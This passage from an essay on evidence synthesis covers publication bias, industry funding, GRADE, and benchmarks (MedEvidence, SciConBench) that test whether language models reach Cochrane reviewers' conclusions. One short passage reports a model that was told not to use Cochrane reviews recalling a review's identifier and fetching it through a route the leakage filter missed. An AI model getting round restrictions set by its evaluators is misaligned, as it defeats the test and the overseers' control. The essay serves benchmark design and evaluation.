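The regression overcorrected for every drug. It cut the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) to almost zero, against 0.26 in the FDA's files, although all the fluoxetine trials had been published. The selection model did better on average, helped by starting guesses that Trinquart and colleagues supplied about how often precise and imprecise trials get published, but it still greatly overestimated the effect of some drugs, such as sertraline. Both sets of estimates were very uncertain. These corrections are useful for showing that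 a conclusion is fragile, but the corrected number isn't reliable enough to take as the answer. A symmetric funnel plot doesn't rule out missing trials either.

### Who paid for the study

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. A risk ratio above 1 means a finding was more common in the sponsored studies.

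| Finding | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

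Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers generated the random sequence, concealed it, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies did better on blinding. A reviewer who relied on these standard checks would have trusted the sponsored studies at least as much as the others. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias the checks cannot explain.

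Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. If companies put their money into drugs that work, sponsored trials would look better even if everyone ran them perfectly. Companies may also test their drugs against weak competitors. That is less innocent, but it changes the question the trial answers, and readers can see which competitor was used in the report. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed both explanations by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. In three trials with other funding, it came out ahead in one.

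Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved. That difference is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsorship also raised the chance that a drug would be the best in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. These results came mainly from the antidepressant trials, and the effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

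Oostrom then looked for the cause. Trials with different sponsors had similar lengths, doses and patients, and adjusting for these features barely changed the result. Adding unpublished trials explained most of the effect. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require *preregistration*, in which researchers record a trial publicly before it starts. Something else may have changed at the same time, and sponsors may have designed their trials differently in ways Oostrom couldn't observe. Still, the most likely explanation is that companies ran fairly ordinary trials and the favorable ones got published.

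Publicly funded researchers also leave results unpublished, so a literature can be incomplete even without commercial funding. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* traced 55 grants from the US National Institutes of Health for trials of psychotherapy for depression and found that 13 had led to no publication. Adding the missing results lowered the estimated effect from 0.52 to 0.39.

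The pattern can be starker in nutrition. López-Moreno and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 trials of unprocessed red meat and cardiovascular risk. In a summary of the review, *Industry-funding analysis of the week* (2025), the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle reports that 29 of the trials had links to the meat industry. Of those 29, six were favourable to meat, 23 were neutral and none were unfavourable. Of the 15 independent trials, none were favourable, four were neutral and 11 were unfavourable.

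That is a striking split, but it is a vote count, and a "neutral" trial may simply have been too small to detect harm. The trials may also have tested different things, since replacing beef with lentils is a different test from replacing it with chicken, and Nestle thinks that sponsors usually influence how the question is framed or how the results are interpreted. Critics of the review responded that researchers' convictions, such as a preference for plant-based diets, also bias results. Nestle agrees, but argues that convictions differ from one researcher to another, whereas money always pushes towards the sponsor's interest.

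### Should funding be a separate item?

Funding predicts results, and in 2013 Cochrane's methodologists argued about whether a risk-of-bias tool should include it. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the sponsorship review, wanted the tool to have a standard item for funding. Bero argued that sponsorship fits the definition of bias because it is associated with a systematic shift in results. Bero's best argument is that leaving funding out makes sense only if reviewers can identify every way in which a sponsor influences a study and measure each one properly, and they can't. The finding that sponsored studies pass the standard checks and still come out more favourable supports this argument.

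Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that the bias usually arises outside the trials themselves. Experienced professionals run most industry trials under detailed written procedures, and there is little evidence that their methods are worse. If a company publishes three sound trials and withholds three disappointing ones, a meta-analysis of the published trials is biased because half the evidence is missing. The published trials are still sound, and marking them down would not recover the missing results.

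Sterne's main example is the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). In 2000 a trial funded by its maker, Merck, found five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with an older drug, naproxen. The trial's published report suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. A reader who dismissed the trial because Merck had paid for it would have dismissed published evidence of harm. Sterne therefore treats industry funding as a reason to search harder for unreported results and to look closely at the sponsor's choice of comparison.

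RoB 2 follows the view of Sterne, its lead author, and has no item for funding, on the grounds that funding would act through the five domains it already covers. Cochrane's handbook discusses funding separately, in the chapter *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*. Since 2023, reviewers have also had ROB-ME, a tool for judging evidence missing from a meta-analysis.

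Oostrom's results mostly support Sterne's account of where the bias lies, since unpublished trials explained most of the gap and trial design explained little. But they also support Bero's position in practice, because a reviewer who can't get the missing trials still knows that sponsored results tend to be inflated, and Oostrom concludes that readers should discount them substantially. How much weight to give funding probably depends on which records a reviewer can get. It adds little once the reviewer has checked a complete registry against the published trials, but it may be the best warning available when the only evidence is a handful of old journal articles from one manufacturer. Experts don't agree on how far a sponsor's name should move the verdict, which is a difficulty for anyone who tests a language model by changing only that name.

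### Whether anyone has repeated it

When an independent team successfully repeats a study, that resolves several doubts about it at once, but in some fields such attempts often fail. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez cited attempts by two drug companies to reproduce published research. Bayer scientists reproduced 21% of the studies they examined, and Amgen scientists confirmed 11% of a set of preclinical cancer studies. Preclinical research uses cells and animals, so these rates are weak evidence about clinical trials.

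Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, tested whether pooling many psychology studies makes up for the weakness of each. They compared 15 meta-analyses with other researchers' large replications on the same topics, in which many laboratories ran the same experiment to a plan fixed in advance and reported the result however it turned out. The effects in the meta-analyses were on average almost three times as large as those in the replications, and the two differed significantly in 12 of the 15 cases. They also applied three methods of correcting for publication bias, but none helped much.

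The comparison is somewhat unfair to meta-analysis. Researchers may prefer to replicate findings they already doubt, and a replication tests one version of an experiment while a meta-analysis averages over many, some of which may work better. Fifteen topics in psychology also can't establish how far to trust meta-analyses of drug trials, which have had registries and regulators for longer. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain a threefold gap. When a large preregistered replication contradicts many small studies, the replication generally deserves more trust. A random-effects meta-analysis can instead favor the small studies, as it did with the large pain trial.

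### GRADE: rating all the evidence together

GRADE combines these grounds into one rating for each outcome. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from other studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers who have used ROBINS-I can also start non-randomised studies at "high", because ROBINS-I already covers bias from confounding, but they usually then lower the rating because of that bias.

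Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons, each typically by one or two levels: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question), imprecision and publication bias. They consider funding as part of publication bias because, under GRADE's guidance, they should suspect missing trials when the evidence consists of small, mostly commercially funded ones.

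Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for non-randomised studies. They may do so when an effect is large, such as one that at least doubles or halves the risk, because modest confounding is unlikely to produce it. They may also do so when higher doses go with larger effects, or when the remaining biases would have worked against the result. For example, if doctors gave a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still did better, confounding has probably hidden some of the benefit.

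Suppose that patients in the four small pain trials knew which treatment they were getting and scored their own pain, while the large trial was properly blinded. A team using the random-effects estimate of 0.37 might reason as follows when rating the trials.

| Reason to lower the rating | In the pain trials | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Unblinded trials with self-rated pain hold 74% of the weight | 1 |
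| Inconsistency | The small trials' intervals don't overlap the large trial's | 1 |
| Indirectness | None, if the patients and doses fit the question | 0 |
| Imprecision | The interval, 0.07 to 0.67, runs from a trivial benefit to a substantial one | 1 |
| Publication bias | Small trials with disappointing results may be missing, but five trials are too few to tell | 0 or 1 |

Three deductions take the rating from "high" to "very low". Another team might stop at "low", arguing that the interval is wide largely because the trials disagree, so deducting for both inconsistency and imprecision penalises the same problem twice.

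A third team might decide that the unblinded trials are too unreliable to pool and base its conclusion on the large trial. Even the top of that trial's interval, 0.10, is a benefit few patients would notice. The team would no longer need to lower its certainty for disagreement between trials, and it could reasonably report with moderate or high certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference. But if half the patients in the large trial never turned up for treatment, its result is only indirect evidence about people who do, and the team would have to lower its certainty about them.

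## Given the same studies, do models reach the reviewers' conclusions?

Polzak and colleagues built a benchmark called MedEvidence to test whether models that read the same studies as reviewers reach the same conclusions. It consists of the 284 questions described earlier, each with five possible answers. The best of the 25 models they tested was right 62.4% of the time.

### How MedEvidence works

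Polzak and colleagues narrowed 6,709 Cochrane publications to 100 reviews. They kept only reviews of 12 or fewer studies, all with an abstract on PubMed, the public index of medical papers. Three annotators turned statements in each review's abstract into questions. Hedged and firm conclusions had the same answer, so if the reviewers had written that a treatment "may reduce" deaths, the answer was "lower". The annotators discarded conclusions that reported a difference but called it very uncertain.

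They also checked that a reader could in principle reproduce each conclusion, by requiring that studies making up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis report usable numbers for the comparison. This check didn't cover the studies' flaws. The questions draw on 329 articles, and the models could read the full text of only 114 and the abstracts of the rest. An abstract usually gives the effect and the number of patients, but it may not mention that the assessors knew who got which treatment. So on some questions, the models may have lacked the facts that made the reviewers doubtful.

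Polzak and colleagues used two main prompts. The plain prompt asked for a rationale followed by one of the five answers, but it did not define the answers, so a model could have used "no difference" to mean "no significant difference", as many abstracts do. The expert-guided prompt told the model it was a Cochrane review author. The model first summarised each article and graded the evidence, using a table that ranked evidence from systematic reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion. It then answered the question from its own summaries.

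The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some were *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and some had extra medical training. Developers have since replaced them with stronger models, so the scores below show what models could do in 2025.

### The scores

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek V3 scored 62.4% (95% confidence interval 56.35% to 68.45%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.4% (54.3% to 66.5%), which is effectively a tie. Guessing would score about 20%. Reasoning models did not consistently outperform others, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did worse than V3. Extra medical training usually lowered the score. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, with little gain after that.

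Three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question. They scored between 65% and 75%, higher than any model. But 15 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 50% to 90%, so the comparison doesn't establish that clinicians are better than the best models. The clinicians' scores do suggest that the questions are hard, or that some of the reviewers' answers are disputable.

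An answer counted only if it matched one of the five options exactly. V3 correctly answered "lower" but lost the mark, apparently because it put the word in bold. Several models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions. But formatting can't be the main reason for the low scores, because Polzak and colleagues found that on average only 58% of the valid answers were correct.

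The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. They seldom gave that answer and often confused it with "no difference". For example, GPT-4.1 read five articles on two ways of managing patients' fluids during surgery. It noted that none of the direct comparisons found a significant difference in major complications, and it answered "no difference", making the vote counter's mistake of treating "not significant" as "no effect". But complication rates were 5% against 15% in one trial and 2% against 8% in another. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because of flaws in the studies, imprecise results and indirect evidence.

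The models were also more accurate when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism towards weak studies. But the pattern partly reflects the models' lower accuracy on questions whose answer is "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", because most of those questions have low-certainty evidence.

The expert-guided prompt did not remove this pattern. It helped the five weakest models but cut V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. This is only weak evidence that asking a model to consider quality is useless, because besides telling the model to grade the evidence, the prompt made it answer from summaries. Any detail missing from a summary could no longer affect the verdict. The grading table also mostly ranks study designs, which doesn't help much when all the studies are randomised trials.

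### Errors with only one study

Some of the errors don't come from conflict between studies. No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study, where the reviewer only has to read the result correctly and decide how far to trust it. Adding studies had no clear effect on accuracy.

Models are now good at identifying what a single trial found. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested whether models could tell from a trial report if the treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. The best model scored 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the possible answers. A system from 2020 had scored 0.78. The newer model may have seen some of the test's answers in training, which could account for part of the gain.

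MedEvidence is more demanding because reviewers often don't accept a trial's reported conclusion. One question was about methylphenidate (Ritalin) for fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. In the only trial, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not significantly in the placebo group. V3 answered that fatigue was lower with the drug, and every other model also got the question wrong. The reviewers had compared the two groups directly and found no difference. As with subgroups, a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

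In another question, a 12-patient trial of the sedating drug doxepin reported that fatigue was significantly less severe with the drug than with placebo. DeepSeek R1 answered "lower". The reviewers thought 12 patients were too few to support a conclusion and chose "insufficient data".

The models could sometimes make this kind of judgement. In a trial of 87 infants that compared two ways of monitoring stomach contents, necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, occurred twice in one group and never in the other. V3 was the only model to give the correct answer, "uncertain effect", and it cited the small sample and the few cases. It had no instruction to consider sample size, so it was evidently able to recognise that a few cases can't settle a question, though it didn't do so reliably.

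### When no single study gives the reviewers' answer

The most revealing result in MedEvidence concerns *source concordance*, the share of individual studies that, read alone, give the same answer as the review. V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study agreed with the review and 41.21% of the time when none did. The table compares these figures with what some simple strategies would score if the concordance labels were perfect.

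| Strategy | Every study agrees with the review | No study agrees with the review |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer that most studies give | 100% | 0% |
| Guessing among the five answers | 20% | 20% |
| Weighing the evidence exactly as the reviewers did | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3's actual score | 92.45% | 41.21% |

We can learn little from the first column about how V3 works, since a model could score well there by copying, counting or careful pooling. The drop of 51 percentage points is more informative. It suggests that V3 tends to defer to what individual studies report, because if it had weighed the studies as the reviewers did, its accuracy should have held up when the reviewers' conclusion differed from those of the studies. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models struggle to evaluate evidence critically.

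But V3 did more than count votes. It was right about two times in five in the second column, where a pure vote counter would never be right because it can only give an answer that at least one study gives.

V3 also departed from the vote count on the stroke question, where the count would have given the right answer. Three trials compared medical treatment with a device that closes a small hole in the heart, and all three, read alone, gave the reviewers' answer of "no difference". V3 answered "uncertain effect". It took into account a secondary analysis from one trial, which found a benefit when counting only patients who had followed their assigned treatment. Reviewers usually rely on the *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps all patients in their randomly assigned groups, because those who stick to a treatment may differ from those who don't.

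Reviewers can reach a correct conclusion that none of the individual studies reached. They may have pooled trials that were each too small to detect a difference, as with the bystander CPR trials, where three results of "no difference" became "higher". Or they may have distrusted the only study, as with doxepin. So low concordance isn't a sign that the review is wrong or that its evidence is poor. A model can also reach the reviewers' conclusion without weighing the evidence. If one trial finds a benefit and another finds harm, "uncertain effect" is an obvious answer, even though neither trial gives it. The model might also remember the published review.

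Pooling is the least likely explanation for V3's correct answers. Polzak and colleagues repeatedly note that its rationales on conflicting trials contain no attempt to combine the results. R1 had the same weakness. It read two trials of donepezil, a dementia drug, in people with multiple sclerosis. In one trial, clinicians' impressions of the patients' thinking were significantly better with the drug (p = 0.036). The other, larger trial had a trend in the same direction (p = 0.097). R1 called these results conflicting, although they hardly disagreed, and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers pooled them and found a significant improvement.

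Some concordance labels may be wrong because they depend on V3 reading each study correctly. Polzak and colleagues gave V3 one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if V3's answer matched the review's. Two clinicians each answered 50 questions from a single study, and their results matched the labels 74% of the time. Some of V3's 41% may therefore come from questions where a study did support the right answer but V3 missed it when reading that study alone.

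The labels may also exaggerate the drop. For a question with only one study, the labelling task is almost identical to the test. If V3 misreads the study, the question goes into the "no study agrees" group and V3 probably gets it wrong in the test too. This builds part of the gap into V3's figures. Accuracy also rose with concordance for other models, so the whole effect is unlikely to be circular, but models that misread the same studies as V3 would share some of the problem. The exact figures of 92% and 41% are less reliable than the general pattern.

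### Does the answer follow the mix of studies?

MedEvidence compares different questions, and those with low concordance may be harder in other ways. It is more direct to keep one question and vary the mix of evidence. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tried this with summaries in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, before researchers had benchmarks like MedEvidence. They tested whether summaries of multiple film reviews or clinical trials reflect the overall balance of opinion or evidence in them.

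The website Rotten Tomatoes publishes the percentage of critics who liked each film, so DeYoung and colleagues could compare that percentage with how positive a summary of the film's reviews sounded. The correlation was 0.84 for summaries by the site's staff and 0.90 for those by GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. For the other systems it ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's summaries were about four times as long as the staff's, which may have raised its correlation.

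Summaries of trials were harder to score. DeYoung and colleagues used a program called RobotReviewer to classify whether each summary reported a significant effect, and compared the classification with the pooled result in the Cochrane review. Even on summaries by the human reviewers, the two matched only 68.6% of the time. About two thirds of the reviews had no significant pooled effect, so labeling every summary "not significant" would have done nearly as well. In one case, the reviewers wrote that low-quality evidence from two small trials showed that ibuprofen "appears to improve" migraine in children. The pooled effect was significant, but RobotReviewer classified the summary as reporting no significant difference. A model's summary could easily score badly on this measure because RobotReviewer misclassified it.

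Across the two kinds of document, DeYoung and colleagues found that the models partly reflected the balance of the evidence. The summaries changed too much when the documents were reordered and too little when the ratio of positive to negative documents changed. The weak response to the ratio resembles the deference in MedEvidence, where conclusions also move less than the evidence requires. The sensitivity to order may have decreased since then. When Polzak and colleagues shuffled the studies, V3's accuracy went from 62.4% to 57.2% and four other models' scores changed by less, all within the margin of error. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out sensitivity to order, because a model could switch from right to wrong on some questions and from wrong to right on others.

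DeYoung and colleagues also proposed having the model write several different summaries as a remedy. A separate program then picks the one that best matches the calculated average of the evidence, or rejects them all. This improved the results, but it moves the weighing of the evidence from the model to the program.

### Where models match or beat people

Models do much better at the earlier stages of a systematic review. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in 2025 by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues, describes otto-SR, which uses language models to select studies, extract their data and rate their risk of bias. Cao and colleagues compared it with graduate-level researchers on the first two tasks.

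| Task | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant studies (sensitivity) | 32,357 citations from five reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting the irrelevant ones (specificity) | The same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

These are large advantages. The comparison on extraction looks fair, because the reference answers came from people who settled discrepancies without knowing which side had given each answer. otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings for randomised trials also agreed closely with the adjudicated ones, scoring 0.98 where 1 is perfect agreement.

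Cao and colleagues then had otto-SR redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. In the new meta-analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. In a 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao calls the performance "superhuman" and reports that the work took two days, compared with an estimated 12 work-years by traditional methods.

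A better search can change a review's conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about how well models reason. Two people checked otto-SR's selections and data before the meta-analyses, and pooling means applying a formula. The published comparisons do not test whether a model, given the pooled result and the flaws in the trials, would reach the reviewers' conclusion. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system uses models such as GPT-4.1, which scored 60.4% on MedEvidence. The same generation of models could therefore be excellent at collecting evidence but mediocre at drawing conclusions from it.

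Extraction isn't always this good. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested language models on extracting data for meta-analyses and found that they usually extracted correct data but missed key information. Task-specific prompts raised the share of information they found by up to 15%. Such omissions could change a verdict even if the model then reasoned perfectly, because a trial with no extracted result is left out of the pooled effect.

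*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026), from a team based mainly at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, comes closer to testing judgement. It used 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in women. The evidence conflicts, and the question remains open. Experts and four models filled in a long questionnaire about each paper, covering its methods, its reliability and how well it met criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. For each paper, three experts from a panel of seven answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge.

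The team then treated each model as a fourth expert and checked whether its answers lowered overall agreement. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano did not lower it, so they disagreed with the experts about as much as the experts disagreed with one another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did lower it, mainly because they were too lenient. For example, one paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, but the Gemini models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on the causal criteria, accepting it as evidence on matters such as dose and even prevention.

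All four models had trouble finding contradictions within a paper. Of the 13 that a human reader had identified, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one when they read the full papers, and the other two models found none. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. All four models could accept a whole paper, so poor use of long text is a likelier explanation than the one the team gives, which is a limit on how much text the models can take in at once. The selection of passages was also a hint about where to look. A model that can recognise a contradiction may still miss it in a normal reading, and a reviewer needs to notice contradictions without a hint.

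The team's results support using language models to read and appraise papers, at least with a detailed questionnaire and on this topic. The team concludes that they also support using the models for automated evidence synthesis, but the models saw each paper separately, so none of them had to reconcile one paper with another. The experiment stopped before the step in the team's planned system where a model would combine the appraisals into a single verdict on whether a microbe causes a cancer.

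## Do models work from the studies, or recall and look up the answer?

A model can give a review's conclusion without combining any studies if it read the review during training or finds it on the web. Both are forms of *leakage*, in which the answers to a test reach the model. Having read the reviews during training may have helped some models on MedEvidence.

Finding the Cochrane review is sensible when someone needs medical advice. It is a problem only in a test of reasoning, because a copied conclusion doesn't show how the model would handle a question that nobody has reviewed.

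### Finding the answer on the web

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed leakage as it happened. A *deep research agent* is an AI system that runs many searches, reads the pages it finds and writes up the results. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, whose logs show every step, on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one set, taken from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page that contained both the question and the answer. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it read such a page and 79% just after. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted "no answer yet" as wrong.

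Leaked answers raise a model's score only on questions it would otherwise have missed. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have added much. Wang and colleagues estimated the inflation at up to 4% on the sets they studied.

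### A test that blocks the published review

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) studied leakage on whole conclusions rather than exam answers, which are short and easy to copy. They built SciConBench from Cochrane's database, with 9,107 reviews in January 2026 and 9,214 by October. For each review, a language model turns the stated objective into a question, and the reviewers' conclusions serve as the answer. The AI has to find the studies on the web, decide which to trust and write a paragraph, whereas MedEvidence gave it the studies.

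To score the paragraph, a program splits both it and the reviewers' conclusions into single facts, such as "the treatment may reduce deaths" or "the evidence is of low certainty". Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compares the two sets of facts to produce three numbers.

- *Precision* measures correctness. The judge labels each of the AI's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. Precision is the share supported, multiplied by one minus the share contradicted.
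- *Recall* measures coverage. It is the share of the reviewers' facts that the AI's paragraph supports.
- *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

Suppose an AI writes ten facts about the pain treatment, and the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Precision is the share supported (0.6) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.54. If the AI's paragraph covers four of the reviewers' eight facts, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.52.

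An F1 of 0.52 is better than it sounds, because an AI loses precision for any true fact that the review doesn't mention, and the AIs wrote much more than the reviewers did. GPT-5.1 averaged at least 47 facts per answer, against about ten in the reviewers' conclusions. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, F1 was 0.95, so the scoring loses little. But an independent team of experts would choose somewhat different facts and probably score well below that, though nobody has measured how far below. The judge seems about as reliable as a doctor. It agreed with two doctors on 70% of the precision labels, and the doctors agreed with each other on 69%.

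Jung and colleagues tried to block both kinds of leakage. Their main comparison uses 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff of any model compared, so that the models could not have memorized them. To stop the AI from looking up the answer, they used a filter that removes search results from Cochrane's sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, and anything published after the review. It also blocks web pages whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a hand check of 150 search results and pages, the filter had caught every copy of the target reviews but missed a few indirect leaks, such as news coverage.

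Some leakage is still possible. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a smaller test built from reviews published since July 2026, points out that a new review can address an old question. The trials behind it came out before the review did, and a previous edition may already have given the same answer. Memory can also help an AI get past a filter. In a later run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had been told not to use Cochrane reviews, but it recalled a review's identifier and used it to fetch the article from Europe PMC, a public archive, by a route the filter didn't cover. Jung and colleagues have since closed that route.

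### Scores with and without the filter

The table gives F1 for six of the eight systems in the main comparison. The first two are OpenAI's deep research agents, and the third is from the search company Perplexity. All three search the web by design, so they have no score without web search.

| System | No web access | Open search | Filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
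| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system did worse with the filter, and the best one, o3-deep-research, lost about a third of its score. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the performance with open search came from finding the review. The filter also blocks trial reports and guidelines that merely mention Cochrane, which could explain some of the loss. The hand check found few such mistakes, so I don't expect them to explain much of it.

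### Searching without gaining

GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 with no web access and 0.300 with filtered search, even though it made about 13 searches and page visits per question when it could search. The drop may be chance, because the sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.037 or more. But if reading the studies had helped much, the score should have gone up. Jung and colleagues ran seven models under all three conditions, including four that anyone can download, and none scored more than 0.022 higher with filtered search than with no web access.

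The simplest explanation is that the models answered largely from memory. The 268 reviews can't have been in GPT-5.1's training data, but many of the trials could have been, along with older reviews and textbooks. Some of the reviewers' facts are also easy to guess. A model that describes the evidence as limited and recommends larger trials will often match Cochrane, whatever the treatment.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found similar behaviour outside medicine. Six models had four attempts at each of a set of obscure factual questions. With no tools, they answered an average of 26.1% correctly at least once. When they could search a collection with every supporting document removed, they got 6.2%. In a related analysis, more than half of the models' searches started from their own guesses, and when they found helpful evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. The parallel with SciConBench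 is loose, because its filter leaves most of the trials in place, so a model that could combine them could still benefit.

Search might also have failed to raise GPT-5.1's score for other reasons. With filtered search, its recall rose from 0.382 to 0.408, but its precision fell from 0.366 to 0.294. So it covered slightly more of what the reviewers said, but it also added more details that the review didn't support, some of which may have been true. GPT-5.1 may also have lacked access to important articles. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) tested AI tools on the 102 articles behind a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Library access raised the number of articles found from 42 to 82 for OpenAI's Codex, and from 15 to 79 for Anthropic's Claude Code.

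GPT-5.1 may therefore have used the studies, but its result shows that a model can score about 0.33 on SciConBench without reading any. A filtered score near that level, such as o3-deep-research's 0.337, is therefore little evidence of synthesis.

In results from September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the filter. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second among the seven recent models in that round, with 0.324, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.312. The round used a different set of 185 reviews, published between July 2025 and September 2026, so the rise from 0.337 is only a rough measure of progress. The models were also not tested without web access, and such a test would have helped to separate better synthesis from better memory. Some of the older reviews may have been in the newer models' training data. The SciConBench dashboard reduces that risk by adding a panel of newly published reviews each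 month, alongside a fixed core set.

### Contradictions, and where they come from

In the main comparison, the share of AI conclusions containing at least one fact that contradicted the review ranged from 44.8% to 84.0% across systems and conditions. These rates depend heavily on how much the AI wrote.

| System | Facts per conclusion | Facts that contradict the review | Conclusions with at least one |
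|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, open search | 53.6 | 4.3% | 84.0% |
| o3-deep-research, open search | 34.2 | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| o3-deep-research, filtered search | 29.9 | 6.3% | 73.1% |
| DR Tulu, filtered search | 15.7 | 5.3% | 44.8% |

DR Tulu, a small open agent from the research institute Ai2, has the lowest rate in the last column because it wrote fewer facts, although a larger share of them contradicted the review than of GPT-5.1's. The judge's mistakes also add up as conclusions get longer. If it wrongly flagged 2% of facts, about 64% of 50-fact conclusions would contain a false alarm. The change in o3-deep-research is more informative, because its conclusions were slightly shorter with the filter on and still contradicted the reviews more often.

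Some of the contradictions are serious. With open search, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence shows the DASH diet, an eating plan widely recommended for high blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had found its effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with evidence of low to very low certainty. This is the error one would expect from a model that repeats common advice, but a single case can't establish the cause.

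Other cases are more debatable. o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. The reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. But the review's conclusion isn't limited to early open operations, and some analyses can find no significant effect even when a larger one suggests that surgery may help.

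Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs to find out where the errors arose. They found synthesis failures in 18 and failures to find or select the right sources in six, with some logs showing both. The models turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the review that described the evidence that way. They also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Twenty logs is a small sample. The analysis may also understate retrieval failures, because a misused study is easier to spot in a log than one the agent never found.

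McGuire supports the emphasis on synthesis. Three AI tools received all 102 articles on the Spanish plume, so they didn't need to search for any. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written each synthesis, judged the syntheses largely accurate. But the syntheses offered little insight, and some contained unsupported claims or exaggerated how much the articles agreed.

### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

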